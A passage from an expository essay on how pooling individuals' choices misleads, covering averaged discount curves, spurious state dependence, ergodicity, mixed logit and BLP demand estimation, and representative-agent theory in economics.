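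average value = Γ(*a*) / [Γ(*a*)*b*^*a*(1/*b* + *t*)^*a*] = 1/(1 + *bt*)^*a*

This is a generalised hyperbola. It falls at a rate of *ab*/(1 + *bt*), which starts at the population's mean rate, *ab*, and declines towards zero. If *t* stands for practice trials instead of years, the same derivation gives a power curve for the average of a population of exponential learners.

Choices can show that this present bias is false. If the two people are offered $80 now or $100 in a year, the patient person waits, because the $100 is worth $90 to them now, and the impatient person takes the $80, because the $100 is worth only $50 to them. If the offer is instead $80 in ten years or $100 in eleven, each person's valuations of the two payments shrink by the same factor, so both choose as before and half still wait. An imaginary person with the average valuations would switch, taking $80 now over a later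 payment worth $70 but preferring $100 in eleven years, worth $15.71, to $80 in ten, worth $13.99.

A researcher can add the same delay to both payments and see whether the share of people choosing each one changes. The shares can stay the same even when individuals are inconsistent, because people may switch in opposite directions. They can also change without present bias if people choose more randomly when the difference in present value is small, since a longer delay shrinks that difference and moves the shares towards one half.

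Reporting the median valuation instead of the mean also avoids the artefact in this case. If everyone discounts exponentially, the order of people from most to least patient is the same at every delay, so the same person is always in the middle and the median curve is that person's own. This works because the people differ only in their discount rate, whereas those whose choices produced the published medians for prospect theory differed in five parameters.

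None of this shows that real people discount exponentially. In *Discounting of Delayed Rewards* (1995), Myerson and Green fitted each person's data separately and found that hyperbola-like curves generally described the data better than exponential ones. Averaged valuations alone can't settle the question, because they would follow a hyperbola-like curve whether the individual curves were exponential or hyperbola-like.

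### When the group itself has to choose

For some purposes the average curve is the right one. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Martin Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what discount rate governments should use to evaluate projects against climate change. Each gave a single constant rate. The answers averaged about 4 percent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and roughly followed a gamma distribution. Weitzman averaged the discount factors that these rates imply, which gives a rate that falls over time. He suggested about 4 percent for the next five years, then 3, 2 and 1 percent for later periods, and zero beyond 300 years.

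The difference is large for distant benefits. At a constant 4 percent, a benefit of $1 million in 200 years is worth about $335 today. Averaging the discount factors over a gamma distribution with Weitzman's mean and spread raises this to about $48,000. The falling rate combines the economists' answers and does not describe how any one of them would discount. Combining them this way is reasonable if each answer is an equally credible estimate of one unknown correct rate. If they instead disagree about how much the future ought to matter, averaging is a compromise between their values, which creates another problem.

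Suppose a planner makes a single choice for the patient and the impatient person by adding up their valuations with equal weight. The planner takes $80 each now over $100 each in a year, but plans to wait for the $100 when the payments are ten and eleven years away. If the planner weighs the two people equally again in year ten, the planner takes the $80 instead. The group's decisions really are present-biased, although neither person is.

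Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that this problem is general. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) shows that if people discount at different rates, any method of combining their preferences must be inconsistent over time unless it ignores unanimous preferences or lets one person dictate. In the experiment in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), participants chose payment streams for others with different discount rates. About three quarters of the participants showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time. An observer who saw only the participants' decisions could easily conclude that the people they chose for were present-biased.

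### Habits that nobody has

Suppose that half of a population picks A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and that each person's choices are independent of their earlier ones. In the pooled data, someone who has just picked A picks it again 82 percent of the time, while someone who has just picked B picks A next only 18 percent of the time. Nine tenths of those who just picked A belong to the group that usually does, so the chance of a repeat is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The previous choice predicts the next one only because it is evidence of which group the person belongs to.

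James Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) distinguishes true from spurious state dependence. In true state dependence, an experience changes the person or their circumstances in a way that affects later choices or outcomes. In spurious state dependence, people differ in lasting ways the analyst has not measured, and their past behaviour predicts their later behaviour only because it reflects those differences. For example, people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Preventing one spell also prevents later ones if unemployment itself damages their prospects, but not if they were always more likely to lose their jobs.

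Separating the two requires panel data, which follow the same people over time, with at least three choices per person. If half of a population starts with A and everyone repeats their last choice 82 percent of the time out of habit, that population produces the same pairs of choices as the population without habits, but different sequences of three.

| Last two choices, in order | Chance of A next, different tastes | Chance of A next, shared habit |
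|---|---|---|
| A, A | 89% | 82% |
| B, A | 50% | 82% |
| A, B | 50% | 18% |
| B, B | 11% | 18% |

With fixed probabilities and no habits, only the number of earlier As matters, not their order, so AABB is as common as ABAB. With the shared habit, AABB is about 21 times as common as ABAB, because it requires one switch instead of three.

Averaging each person's repeat rate removes differences in taste but introduces the opposite error in short histories, where it understates repetition. If everyone tosses a fair coin three times, an analyst can calculate for each person the proportion of heads in the first two tosses that are followed by another head. Among people with at least one such head, the expected proportion is 42 percent, not 50, so chance alone looks like a tendency to switch. Panel records usually begin after people have been choosing for years, so the first recorded choice already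 reflects both taste and any habit. Heckman's methods model that first choice explicitly.

Drifting tastes are harder to rule out. If someone's liking for A slowly rises and falls, they will choose A in clusters even without a habit. Similarly, Birnbaum found that some participants' choices between gambles resembled each other less as time passed. The best remedy is to change one choice without changing taste, for example with a temporary discount for randomly selected shoppers. If these shoppers still buy the product more often than the others after the price returns to normal, the purchase itself had an effect.

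Some habits do survive such checks. In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (2010), Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi found that households buying margarine and refrigerated orange juice tended to stay with the brand they had last bought, even after allowing very flexibly for differences in taste. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the order of each household's purchases. Shuffling doesn't change a household's tastes, so if unmeasured differences between households had produced the effect, it would have remained.

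### Differences between people and changes within one person

Pooling can also mislead about how two measurements are related. Suppose Ana types 40 words a minute and makes eight errors a page, while Ben, who is more practised, types 80 words a minute and makes two. Across people, faster typing goes with fewer errors. But if either of them types faster than usual on a given day, they make more errors, so advising Ana to type faster would be a mistake. Robinson's equation for areas also applies here, with people in place of areas and occasions in place of residents.

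The general condition for inferring individual behavior from population behavior, or the reverse, is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if averages over many people at one moment equal averages over one person for a long time. In practice, this requires that everyone follows a process with the same statistical properties and that these properties don't change. A population in which everyone picks A with probability 0.6 on each choice is ergodic. The population with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 is not, because half the people pick A at any moment, while each person picks it either 90% or 10% of the time.

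In *Lack of Group-to-Individual Generalizability Is a Threat to Human Subjects Research* (2018), Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus measured how far psychological data depart from this ideal. Using six data sets that followed people over many occasions, they compared correlations across people on one occasion with correlations over time within one person. To make the comparison fair, they used equal numbers of people and occasions, between 87 and 94 of each. The averages agreed to some degree, but the variation around them was two to four times as large for individuals as for groups. A correlation from a group study could therefore be about right on average but badly wrong for a particular patient.

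Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried correctly objected in a 2019 letter that ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for generalising from groups to individuals. If an extra hour of sleep raises everyone's alertness by the same amount, and people who are naturally more alert sleep no more or less than others, a group study will find the correct effect for each person. The population is still not ergodic, because people's average alertness differs.

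Some of the extra variation between individuals in Fisher's comparison may also be noise. A person's mood today resembles their mood yesterday, so 90 reports from one person contain less independent information than single reports from 90 people. Correlations within individuals would therefore vary more than group correlations even if everyone had the same true correlation. The group correlations also come from the same people on every occasion, which keeps them similar. The two-to-fourfold difference is good evidence that individual estimates vary widely, but it probably overstates how much people truly differ.

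### Averages that keep the shape

Sometimes a researcher can avoid distortion by choosing what to average. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives the example of five people of different ability, whose error rates all rise equally steeply as problems get harder. Averaging their error rates at each level of difficulty produces a flatter curve than any of theirs, because the five curves rise at different levels of difficulty. If the researcher instead averages the difficulties at which the five people reach each error rate, the resulting curve is as steep as the originals.

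Psychologists do something similar with response times. For each person, they find the times below which 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of responses fall. They then average each of these quantiles across people.

| Response time in milliseconds | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast person | 350 | 380 | 400 | 420 | 450 |
| Slow person | 700 | 760 | 800 | 840 | 900 |
| Average | 525 | 570 | 600 | 630 | 675 |

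Pooling the responses would give two humps, one near 400 milliseconds and one near 800, with at most a tenth of the responses between 450 and 700. Averaging the quantiles gives a single hump with the same shape as each person's. The average is still a poor prediction for both people, because neither typically takes 600 milliseconds, but it fairly summarizes how their response times spread out.

This works because the two distributions differ only in position and width. Each quantile then equals a person's position plus their width multiplied by a number that is the same for everyone, and this formula meets Estes's rule. If the distributions also differ in shape, the method is no longer exact. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* cites simulations by Rouder and Speckman, who advised against using the method by default because for some distributions the estimates stay wrong however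 much data the researcher collects. For the Weibull distribution, a common model of response times, they found that averaging quantiles worked better in small samples than maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting such a model.

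## How mixed tastes change substitution between options

When a company launches a product or a city opens a bus route, planners want to know which existing options people will give up for it. They can forecast this by fitting a model of one person's choices to the population's choice shares. If people's tastes differ, the forecast can be badly wrong even when the model correctly describes how each person chooses.

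### Luce's rule and the logit formula

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simple rule for choice probabilities. A person gives each option a positive weight, *v*, and chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. With A, B and C on offer,

P(A) = *v*(A) / [*v*(A) + *v*(B) + *v*(C)]

Dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the total and leaves *v*(A)/*v*(B), which does not depend on C. Someone who picks A nine times as often as B will therefore still do so after C is added. Under this property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a new option reduces each existing option's share of a person's choices by the same proportion.

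Economists usually arrive at the same rule through a random utility model, in which a person always picks the option with the highest utility, but utilities vary from one occasion to the next. Option *j* has utility *V*ⱼ + *ε*ⱼ, where *V*ⱼ is fixed and *ε*ⱼ is random. If the random parts are independent and each falls below *z* with probability exp(−*e*^(−*z*)), the type I extreme value distribution, then

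P(*j*) = *e*^(*V*ⱼ) / Σₖ *e*^(*V*ₖ)

This is the logit formula, which is Luce's rule with weights *e*^*V*. To see why it holds, we can treat each option as a bell that rings at random, with a higher utility meaning an earlier ring. Under this distribution, option *j*'s bell rings at an average rate of *e*^(*V*ⱼ). If A's bell rings nine times an hour on average and B's once, A's rings first nine times out of ten. With two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which AI developers use to train reward models.

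### A third option in a mixed population

Suppose half of a population gives A, B and C the weights 9, 1 and 9, and the other half gives them 1, 9 and 1. Everyone follows Luce's rule.

| | A, when only A and B are on offer | A, from all three | B, from all three | C, from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with weights 9, 1, 9 | 90% | 47.4% | 5.3% | 47.4% |
| People with weights 1, 9, 1 | 10% | 9.1% | 81.8% | 9.1% |
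| Whole population | 50% | 28.2% | 43.5% | 28.2% |

In each row for a single type of person, the ratio of A to B is the same before and after C arrives. In the population, A and B start equally popular, but B ends up about one and a half times as popular as A. C appeals mostly to people who would otherwise have chosen A, so it takes 22 points from A and only 6 from B.

A researcher who tested all three pairs in this population would find a 50/50 split every time. A logit model fitted to those pooled choices would give the options equal weights and predict that each gets a third of the choices when all three are available. If the company that makes A launched C, the model would therefore predict that the company's share would rise from 50 to 67 percent. It would actually rise to 56 percent, because most of C's customers would be people who already buy A.

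The same error can mislead a regulator who sees the three final shares and must decide whether the makers of A and C may merge. The logit model predicts that if A disappeared, its buyers would divide between B and C in proportion to their shares, so 39 percent would go to C, but in fact 77 percent would. The regulator would underestimate how closely A and C compete, and so how much the merged company could raise its prices.

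Pooled choices can still satisfy IIA when people's tastes differ a good deal, as long as those who lean towards A are, on average, no more or less likely to choose C than everyone else. Let *p* be a person's chance of choosing A from A and B, and *q* their chance of choosing C from all three. By IIA, their chance of choosing A from all three is *p*(1 − *q*). Averaged over the population, the ratio of A to B stays the same when C is added only if *p* and *q* are uncorrelated across people.

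### Red buses and blue buses

IIA can also fail within one person. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and the bus company then adds a blue bus. Because the buses differ only in colour, she will probably still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, which changes the ratio of driving to red buses from 1:1 to 2:1. Luce's rule instead gives all three options the same weight, so it predicts that she will drive only a third of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection to the rule in 1960.

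The logit formula fails here because it assumes that the random parts of the utilities are independent, but on a morning when the commuter feels like taking a bus, both buses appeal to her. In the population with mixed tastes, the formula is correct for each person and fails only for the total.

The two cases can produce the same pooled shares. If half of a population always drives and the other half always takes a bus of either colour, the shares are also 50% and 50% before the blue bus arrives, and 50%, 25% and 25% afterwards. A city that wants to persuade drivers to try the bus therefore needs to find out whether they already take it on other days.

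### Mixed logit

The usual remedy is to put the differences in taste into the model. In a mixed logit, also called a random-coefficients logit, each person has a set of coefficients, *β*, that measure how much they care about each attribute of an option, such as price or size. Given *β*, the person follows the logit formula. The analyst cannot observe *β*, so, as *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (2026) explains, the model averages the formula over all the values *β* could take:

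P(*j*) = ∫ [*e*^(*β*·*x*ⱼ) / Σₖ *e*^(*β*·*x*ₖ)] *f*(*β*) d*β*

Here *x*ⱼ lists the attributes of option *j*, and *f* describes how common each set of coefficients is. The calculation for the mixed population above is a mixed logit with two equally common sets of coefficients.

In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) proved that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as the analyst likes, under mild conditions such as continuous preferences and no ties. They approximate each person's utility by a polynomial in the attributes, with coefficients that vary between people. They then add extreme value noise, which turns the choices into logit probabilities, and make it so small that it hardly affects which option each person chooses. The theorem therefore covers the commuter with two buses as well as populations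 with mixed tastes.

Adding polynomial terms to utility can greatly change the market shares a model can produce. Suppose people choose between a small, a medium and a large car, size is the only attribute, and the medium car is exactly halfway between the others. If utility is a straight-line function of size, the medium car's utility is always the average of the other two, so it can never be anyone's clear favourite, and no mixture of such people can give it more than a third of sales. Adding the square of size removes this limit. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) shows that, for a fixed list of options, straight-line utility avoids such limits exactly when the options' attributes are affinely independent. The three cars fail this condition because the medium one is halfway between the other two.

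McFadden and Train point out that their theorem does not specify which distribution of tastes to use or how many terms the polynomial needs. It also does not guarantee that data can determine either. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) similarly notes that the model's flexibility makes it hard to identify and estimate. A mixed logit that fits well is therefore weak evidence that the population consists of logit choosers with the estimated tastes.

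Failing to find mixed tastes is also weak evidence that people agree. In one of McFadden and Train's simulations, people disagreed about whether an attribute was good or bad: half had a coefficient of 1.5 on it and half had −0.5. With 1,000 choices, a test for mixing at the 5 percent level detected the disagreement only 8 percent of the time. When half the people cared only about one attribute and the rest only about another, the test detected the difference 40 percent of the time.

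*Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns* (Brownstone and Train, 1999) used mixed logits to forecast demand for new products without imposing IIA. The data came from a survey in which 4,654 people chose among six hypothetical vehicles that ran on petrol, methanol, natural gas or electricity. The mixed logit fitted significantly better than a plain logit and showed large variation in how people valued electric vehicles. McFadden and Train thought this variation was so large that it probably reflected unmeasured similarities between the vehicles as well as differences in taste.

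### Inferring tastes from market shares

In *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) developed a way to estimate a mixed logit from sales figures, without individual records. The method is now a standard tool for predicting the effects of mergers and the value of new products, as Conlon and Gortmaker (2020) note in *Best Practices for Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP*.

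Berry and colleagues wanted to avoid a particular consequence of IIA. If a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes have the same market share, a plain logit predicts that a rise in the price of a BMW will send equal numbers of customers to each. They used the sales, list prices and characteristics of nearly every car model sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990, which gave 2,217 observations. They also used the number of American households and a survey of household incomes. In a version with one characteristic, household *i* gets this utility from car *j*:

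*α* ln(*y*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ) + (*β* + *σν*ᵢ)*x*ⱼ + *ξ*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *y* is income, *p* is price and *x* is a characteristic such as size. The average taste for size is *β*, its spread across households is *σ*, and *ν*ᵢ is household *i*'s position on a bell curve. The term *ξ*ⱼ covers things like style and prestige, which buyers know but the analyst does not. The last term, *ε*ᵢⱼ, is extreme value noise. Households can also choose not to buy a new car, which is called the outside option.

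The part of utility that everyone shares is *δ*ⱼ = *βx*ⱼ + *ξ*ⱼ. The analyst guesses *α* and *σ*, simulates many households, and calculates the share each car would get for some starting values of *δ*. If the predicted share of a car is too low, its *δ* has to rise, so the analyst updates every car at once:

new *δ*ⱼ = old *δ*ⱼ + ln(actual share of *j*) − ln(predicted share of *j*)

Berry and colleagues proved that repeating this step leads to the only set of *δ* values that reproduces the actual shares. Subtracting *βx*ⱼ from *δ*ⱼ then gives *ξ*ⱼ, the car's unobserved quality.

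Every guess at *α* and *σ* therefore fits the shares perfectly, and the analyst needs another way to choose between guesses. Berry and colleagues assumed that unobserved quality is unrelated, on average, to the observed characteristics of all the cars on sale. They chose the parameters whose estimated *ξ* values came closest to meeting this assumption.

They allowed *ξ* to be related to price, because companies charge more for a stylish car. To deal with this, they used instruments, which are variables that affect price but are assumed to be unrelated to *ξ*. These included the totals of characteristics such as size and power across rival companies' cars, since a car with many close rivals usually has a lower markup. Instruments made a large difference even in a plain logit. Without them, the estimates implied that for 1,494 of the 2,217 observations, demand responded so weakly to price that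 the company could have earned more by charging more. With them, the number fell to 22.

The full model predicted much more sensible substitution. A $1,000 rise in the price of a Lexus LS400 increased predicted sales of the BMW 735i by 0.336 percent and of the small Mazda 323 by 0.002 percent, whereas a plain logit predicts the same percentage for both. The plain logit also predicted that about 91 percent of the customers who gave up a given car would not buy a new car at all. In the full model, the figure was 10 to 28 percent for the 13 cars that Berry and colleagues listed, though they suspected even this was too high.

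They also report using the model to predict how the 1973 rise in petrol prices would affect the fuel economy of new cars. The predictions were almost exact for 1974 and 1975, then worsened as companies introduced more efficient cars, because the predictions held the range of cars fixed. This is encouraging, but a weaker test than a true forecast if the estimates came from data that include those years.

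The estimates of individual tastes behind these substitution patterns are less believable than the patterns themselves. For distance driven per dollar of fuel, the estimated average taste was −0.122 and the spread was 1.050. If tastes follow a bell curve, about 55 percent of households would prefer a car that costs more to run. A more likely explanation is that some households care a lot about fuel costs and others hardly care, which a bell curve represents badly. The taste estimates also depended on the model of production costs. When Berry and colleagues let a car's cost depend on how many the company made, the estimated spread in tastes for power fell by about two thirds, but the substitution patterns stayed similar.

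### What shares alone identify

*Estimating Discrete Choice Demand Models with Sparse Market-Product Shocks* (2025) explains the basic difficulty by counting equations and unknowns. Each product in each market supplies one equation, its share, and one unknown, its *ξ*. The parameters of the taste distribution add more unknowns, so there are always more unknowns than equations. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) notes that for any given taste distribution, exactly one set of *δ* values matches the shares. As with voting totals, many different populations fit the data perfectly, and choosing between them requires further assumptions.

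Differences between markets help reveal mixed tastes only if the analyst also makes an assumption about unobserved quality. Suppose A and B have equal shares in cities that sell only those two, while in cities that also sell C, the shares of A, B and C are 28, 44 and 28 percent. Mixed tastes can explain this even if the cities are otherwise alike. But a plain logit fits equally well if B is better, relative to A, in the cities that sell C. An analyst who assumes that unobserved quality does not depend on which rivals are present can reject the plain logit. But if C's maker avoided cities where A was strong, the analyst would mistake the effect of that decision for mixed tastes. Berry and colleagues found it much harder to separate the average taste from its spread with one year of data than with all twenty, as one would expect if the information comes from changes in what is on sale.

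Recent work refines the assumptions but still needs them. *Conditional-Moment Estimation and Inference in the BLP Model* (2026) relies on instruments that are unrelated to unobserved quality. *Estimating Demand with Recentered Instruments* (2025) allows for the possibility that companies choose product characteristics with unobserved quality in mind. It uses random changes in costs and subtracts from each instrument its average value across the ways those changes could have turned out. The remaining variation comes from the random cost changes rather than the companies' plans, but the analyst has to know how those changes could have turned out.

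Another uncertain input is the number of people who could have bought something but did not. Berry and colleagues counted every household as a potential buyer of a new car each year. If they had counted only a fifth as many, with the same sales, the plain logit's predicted share of customers leaving the market would have fallen from about 91 percent to about 54 percent.

A survey can supply some of the information that market shares lack by asking buyers what they would have chosen if their first choice had been unavailable. In the mixed population, 77 percent of A's buyers would name C, compared with the 39 percent that a plain logit predicts, so their answers would reveal the mixture in a single market. *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 2004) used buyers' second choices in this way and obtained good estimates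 of substitution between car models.

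## When a population does behave like one chooser

Macroeconomists often model all of a country's consumers as a representative agent, one imagined chooser whose purchases equal the population's total. Demand theory, which studies how purchases depend on prices and income, gives exact conditions for such a chooser to exist, but few real populations meet them. A population's total purchases can also be more orderly than the purchases of the people in it, which makes the total a poor guide to how individuals choose.

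### Gorman's condition

A population buys what one person with its total income would buy only if it doesn't matter who has the money. Suppose bread costs £1 a loaf. One buyer takes 10 loaves plus one for every £5 of income. Another takes 30 loaves plus one for every £5 in the first case, or one for every £2 in the second.

| Incomes of first and second buyer | Second buys an extra loaf per £5 | Second buys an extra loaf per £2 |
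|---|---|---|
| £300 and £200 | 70 + 70 = 140 | 70 + 130 = 200 |
| £200 and £300 | 50 + 90 = 140 | 50 + 180 = 230 |

Moving £100 between the buyers changes the total number of loaves they buy by £100 times the difference in how many loaves each buys with an extra pound. The total therefore stays the same only if both spend an extra pound the same way, and for every possible transfer only if this holds at every income. Buyers with identical tastes can fail this condition. If both take √*y* loaves at income *y*, they buy 20 loaves between them with £100 each, but only 16 if one has £196 and the other £4.

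Each person's purchases must therefore follow a straight line in income, with the same slope for everyone. In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out which preferences produce such lines. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2013), in *Gorman revisited*, write the highest utility that person *i* can reach with income *y*ᵢ at prices *p* as

*v*ᵢ = (*y*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ(*p*)) / *b*(*p*)

Here *a*ᵢ is often interpreted as the cost of the person's necessities, and *b* is a price index that is the same for everyone. A standard result, Roy's identity, gives the person's purchases of good *k* as minus the effect of its price on *v*ᵢ, divided by the effect of income on *v*ᵢ:

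*x*ᵢₖ = ∂*a*ᵢ/∂*p*ₖ + (*y*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) · (∂*b*/∂*p*ₖ)/*b*

An extra pound of income raises purchases of *k* by (∂*b*/∂*p*ₖ)/*b*, whoever receives it. Adding the equation up over everyone gives the same equation, with total income in place of *y*ᵢ and the sum of the *a*ᵢ in place of *a*ᵢ. The population therefore buys exactly what one person with that total income and those preferences would, as long as nobody is too poor for the equation to apply.

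Cherchye and colleagues tested Gorman's condition on 342 Spanish households, using five quarters of spending on 15 kinds of goods. The purchases of 326 households were consistent with maximising some utility function. Gorman's condition requires that one value for an extra pound in each quarter fit all 326 at once, and no set of values did. The condition also failed in every group of two or more households matched on age, schooling, household size and number of children. Even an algorithm that could group households in any way needed at least 90 groups to satisfy it. Five quarters give a household few chances to make inconsistent choices, so the consistency of the 326 is weak evidence of rationality, but the condition's failure is more striking because the test is so lenient. Some of the failures may come from misreported spending, since the test requires an exact fit.

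A population can also have a representative agent if its members' incomes always stay in the same proportion to one another. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, notes that people's tastes may then differ, provided that, at given prices, the share of income each person spends on each good doesn't change with their income. He considers this assumption as implausible as Gorman's.

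A representative with the same kind of preferences as the population is even harder to find. Jackson and Yariv's *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* shows that one exists only if individual utility is linear in what people receive, so that each extra unit is worth as much as the last. A trait such as risk aversion must also enter utility as a separate term.

### Rational people, shapeless totals

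Without such conditions, consistent people can produce inconsistent totals even if their incomes never change. Suppose two people have £12 each. One buys six coffees before buying any tea, and the other buys six teas before buying any coffee.

| Prices | Coffee drinker buys | Tea drinker buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea £1, coffee £2 | 6 coffees | 6 teas, 3 coffees | 6 teas, 9 coffees |
| Tea £2, coffee £1 | 3 teas, 6 coffees | 6 teas | 9 teas, 6 coffees |

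The pair chose the first total at the first prices and the second total at the second prices, though each time they could have bought the other total for £21 of their £24. A single consumer who did this would violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing one basket when another is affordable and then choosing the other when the first is affordable. The pair also buys more of each drink when it is the more expensive one. Each person chooses consistently, but the two spend an extra pound differently.

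In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how general the problem is by studying excess demand, which is what people want to hold at given prices minus what they already own. If all consumers are rational in the textbook sense, total excess demand has three properties. It changes without jumps as prices change. What people want to buy is worth exactly as much as what they want to sell. Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing. Debreu proved that any function with these properties is the total excess demand of some population of rational consumers, leaving aside prices very close to zero. Rationality alone therefore does not guarantee that a market has only one set of prices at which supply equals demand, or that prices will settle there.

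Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that a population may not behave like one chooser even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. For any particular set of preferences, total demand gets close to a multiple of one person's demand when incomes are equal enough. But no fixed degree of income equality works for all preferences, because some preferences make purchases change sharply with a small change in income.

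These theorems use constructed populations to show what could happen, so they don't establish that real markets behave this badly. They do mean that an economist who finds an orderly total cannot credit it to individual rationality alone.

### The case against the representative agent

Kirman argued that macroeconomists adopted the representative agent to escape this result, since a single maximiser has the orderly demand that a population may lack. He thought the device deserved "a decent burial", and its lack of theoretical justification was only one of his objections.

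A representative who matches the total today may not match it after a change in policy. Kirman cites a model by Kupiec and Sharpe of rules that limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The rules bind only some investors, so the representative who fitted the market before the rules gives misleading predictions about the market afterwards.

Treating a population as one consumer also makes tests of a theory hard to interpret. National consumption responds less to changes in income than a single far-sighted consumer's would, and many economists took this as evidence against the theory that people spend according to their long-run income. However, Clarida obtained the same weak response from a model in which everyone follows that theory and people differ only in age. The mismatch may therefore come from modeling the nation as one consumer rather than from the theory.

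One of Kirman's objections is that the representative can prefer a change that makes every real person worse off. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, constructs a case with two consumers who always have equal incomes, and a representative who matches their total purchases at every price and income. When the price of one good doubles, each real consumer needs 75 percent more income to be as well off as before, but the representative needs only about 12 percent more. If a government doubled the price and raised both incomes by 40 percent, the representative would prefer the change even though both consumers would be worse off.

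This happens because the compensation for a small price rise is roughly the rise multiplied by the quantity bought. At first one consumer needs slightly more compensation than the other, so a payment based on their average purchases leaves that consumer a little short. Jerison gave both consumers unusual preferences that make them buy far less of the good as soon as they are slightly worse off than at the start. The consumer who was left short now buys much less, which lowers the compensation calculated for the representative at the next price rise. That payment is too small for both consumers, and the shortfall grows.

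### What defenders reply

Jerison thought that abandoning representative consumers would be going too far. In the first example of such a reversal, which he published in 1984, a payment of less than 0.5 percent of total income would have brought the representative into agreement with the real consumers. He also showed that the gap must be small if the representative divides income between goods in the same proportions however large the income is, as in most macroeconomic models. If the representative always spends half its income on each of two goods, doubling one price creates a gap of at most about 6 percent.

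In a calculation by Robert Lucas, a representative consumer would give up 42 percent of initial consumption to have it grow by 6 percent a year instead of 3. In Jerison's examples of the same change in growth, the representative and the real consumers differed by less than 3.4 percent in the wealth they needed as compensation. The representative consumer's strong taste for growth must therefore have come from something other than a difference between its preferences and those of the real consumers.

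Defenders can also point out that national spending data rarely violate the axioms that a single consumer would satisfy, but this is weaker support than it sounds because total spending usually grows. This year's purchases would often have been unaffordable last year, which leaves few chances for a contradiction to appear in the data.

The representative consumer's preferences have a clear meaning in one case. If a planner redistributes income optimally at all prices, total demand behaves like that of one consumer with the planner's preferences. But *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) shows that the reverse does not follow, so finding a representative consumer does not show that anyone has distributed income well.

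The defence is good enough for many calculations about totals when the mix of people stays much the same, but it does not justify inferring individuals' preferences. Jerison's limits apply when all real consumers agree about a change, but most policies help some people and hurt others.

### Order that no individual has

Gary Becker described the opposite failure in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Suppose consumers have £12 each to spend on tea and coffee, and each picks a point on the budget line at random. When tea costs £1, they buy anything from 0 to 12 teas, and 6 on average. When it costs £2, they can buy at most 6, and the average falls to 3. In a large population, total demand falls smoothly as the price rises, just as it would if everyone chose to spend half their income on each drink. Demand falls because a higher price removes the options with the most tea. An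 economist who inferred that people like the two drinks equally would be describing preferences that nobody has. Becker's argument explains why demand falls but not by how much, which depends on the assumption that all points on the line are equally likely.

Werner Hildenbrand found that differences in income can have a similar effect. A price rise has two effects on a buyer. It makes other goods relatively cheaper, which always reduces purchases of the good, and it makes the buyer poorer. Being poorer can increase purchases of a good such as cheap bread, so one person's demand can rise with the price. Let *x*(*y*) be purchases at income *y* and *f*(*y*) the density of people at that income. A small price rise costs a buyer *x* for each unit of the rise, and so reduces purchases by *x* · *x*′(*y*) through lost income. The average reduction is

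∫ *x* · *x*′ · *f* d*y* = −½ ∫ *x*² · *f*′ d*y*

by integration by parts, since people with no income buy nothing and hardly anyone is at the very top. If each higher income class contains fewer people, *f*′ is negative and the average reduction is positive, even if some individuals buy more. Total demand then falls when the price rises.

The argument assumes that people at different incomes have the same mix of tastes. Kirman also rejects the income distribution it requires, because the poorest class is not actually the largest. Hildenbrand later assumed instead that purchases become more spread out when everyone's income rises by the same amount, which can be checked against spending surveys. Jerison reports that French, British and American data are consistent with this pattern. In a related example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, widely spread preferences lead to orderly demand as long as people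 stay within their budgets, even if they don't maximise anything.

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found similar order in a market. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), they replaced human traders with programs that named prices at random, with a rule against trading at a loss. A program that valued an item at £10 might bid anything up to £10, and one whose cost was £4 might ask for any price from £4 up. On average, the programs captured nearly 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. The rule allows a trade only when the buyer values the item at more than the seller's cost. The auction also matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, and these tend to come from the traders with the most to gain. Without the rule, the programs did much worse in some markets.

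Gode and Sunder's result is strong evidence that a market can be efficient without clever traders, though it does not show that human traders behave randomly. The result is weaker for prices than for efficiency. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later showed that random traders' average price can stay far from the price at which supply equals demand, unless the supply and demand curves are roughly symmetrical.

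### Do individual biases cancel?

Some economists hope that markets remove biases in the same way. Schneider (2019) proves in *A Bias Aggregation Theorem* that a market price can be unbiased even if every trader is biased in the same direction. The traders buy and sell a security that pays $1 if some event happens. They value a gamble as *θ* times its expected utility plus (1 − *θ*) times the utility of its worst outcome, so they overweight the worst outcome when *θ* is below 1.

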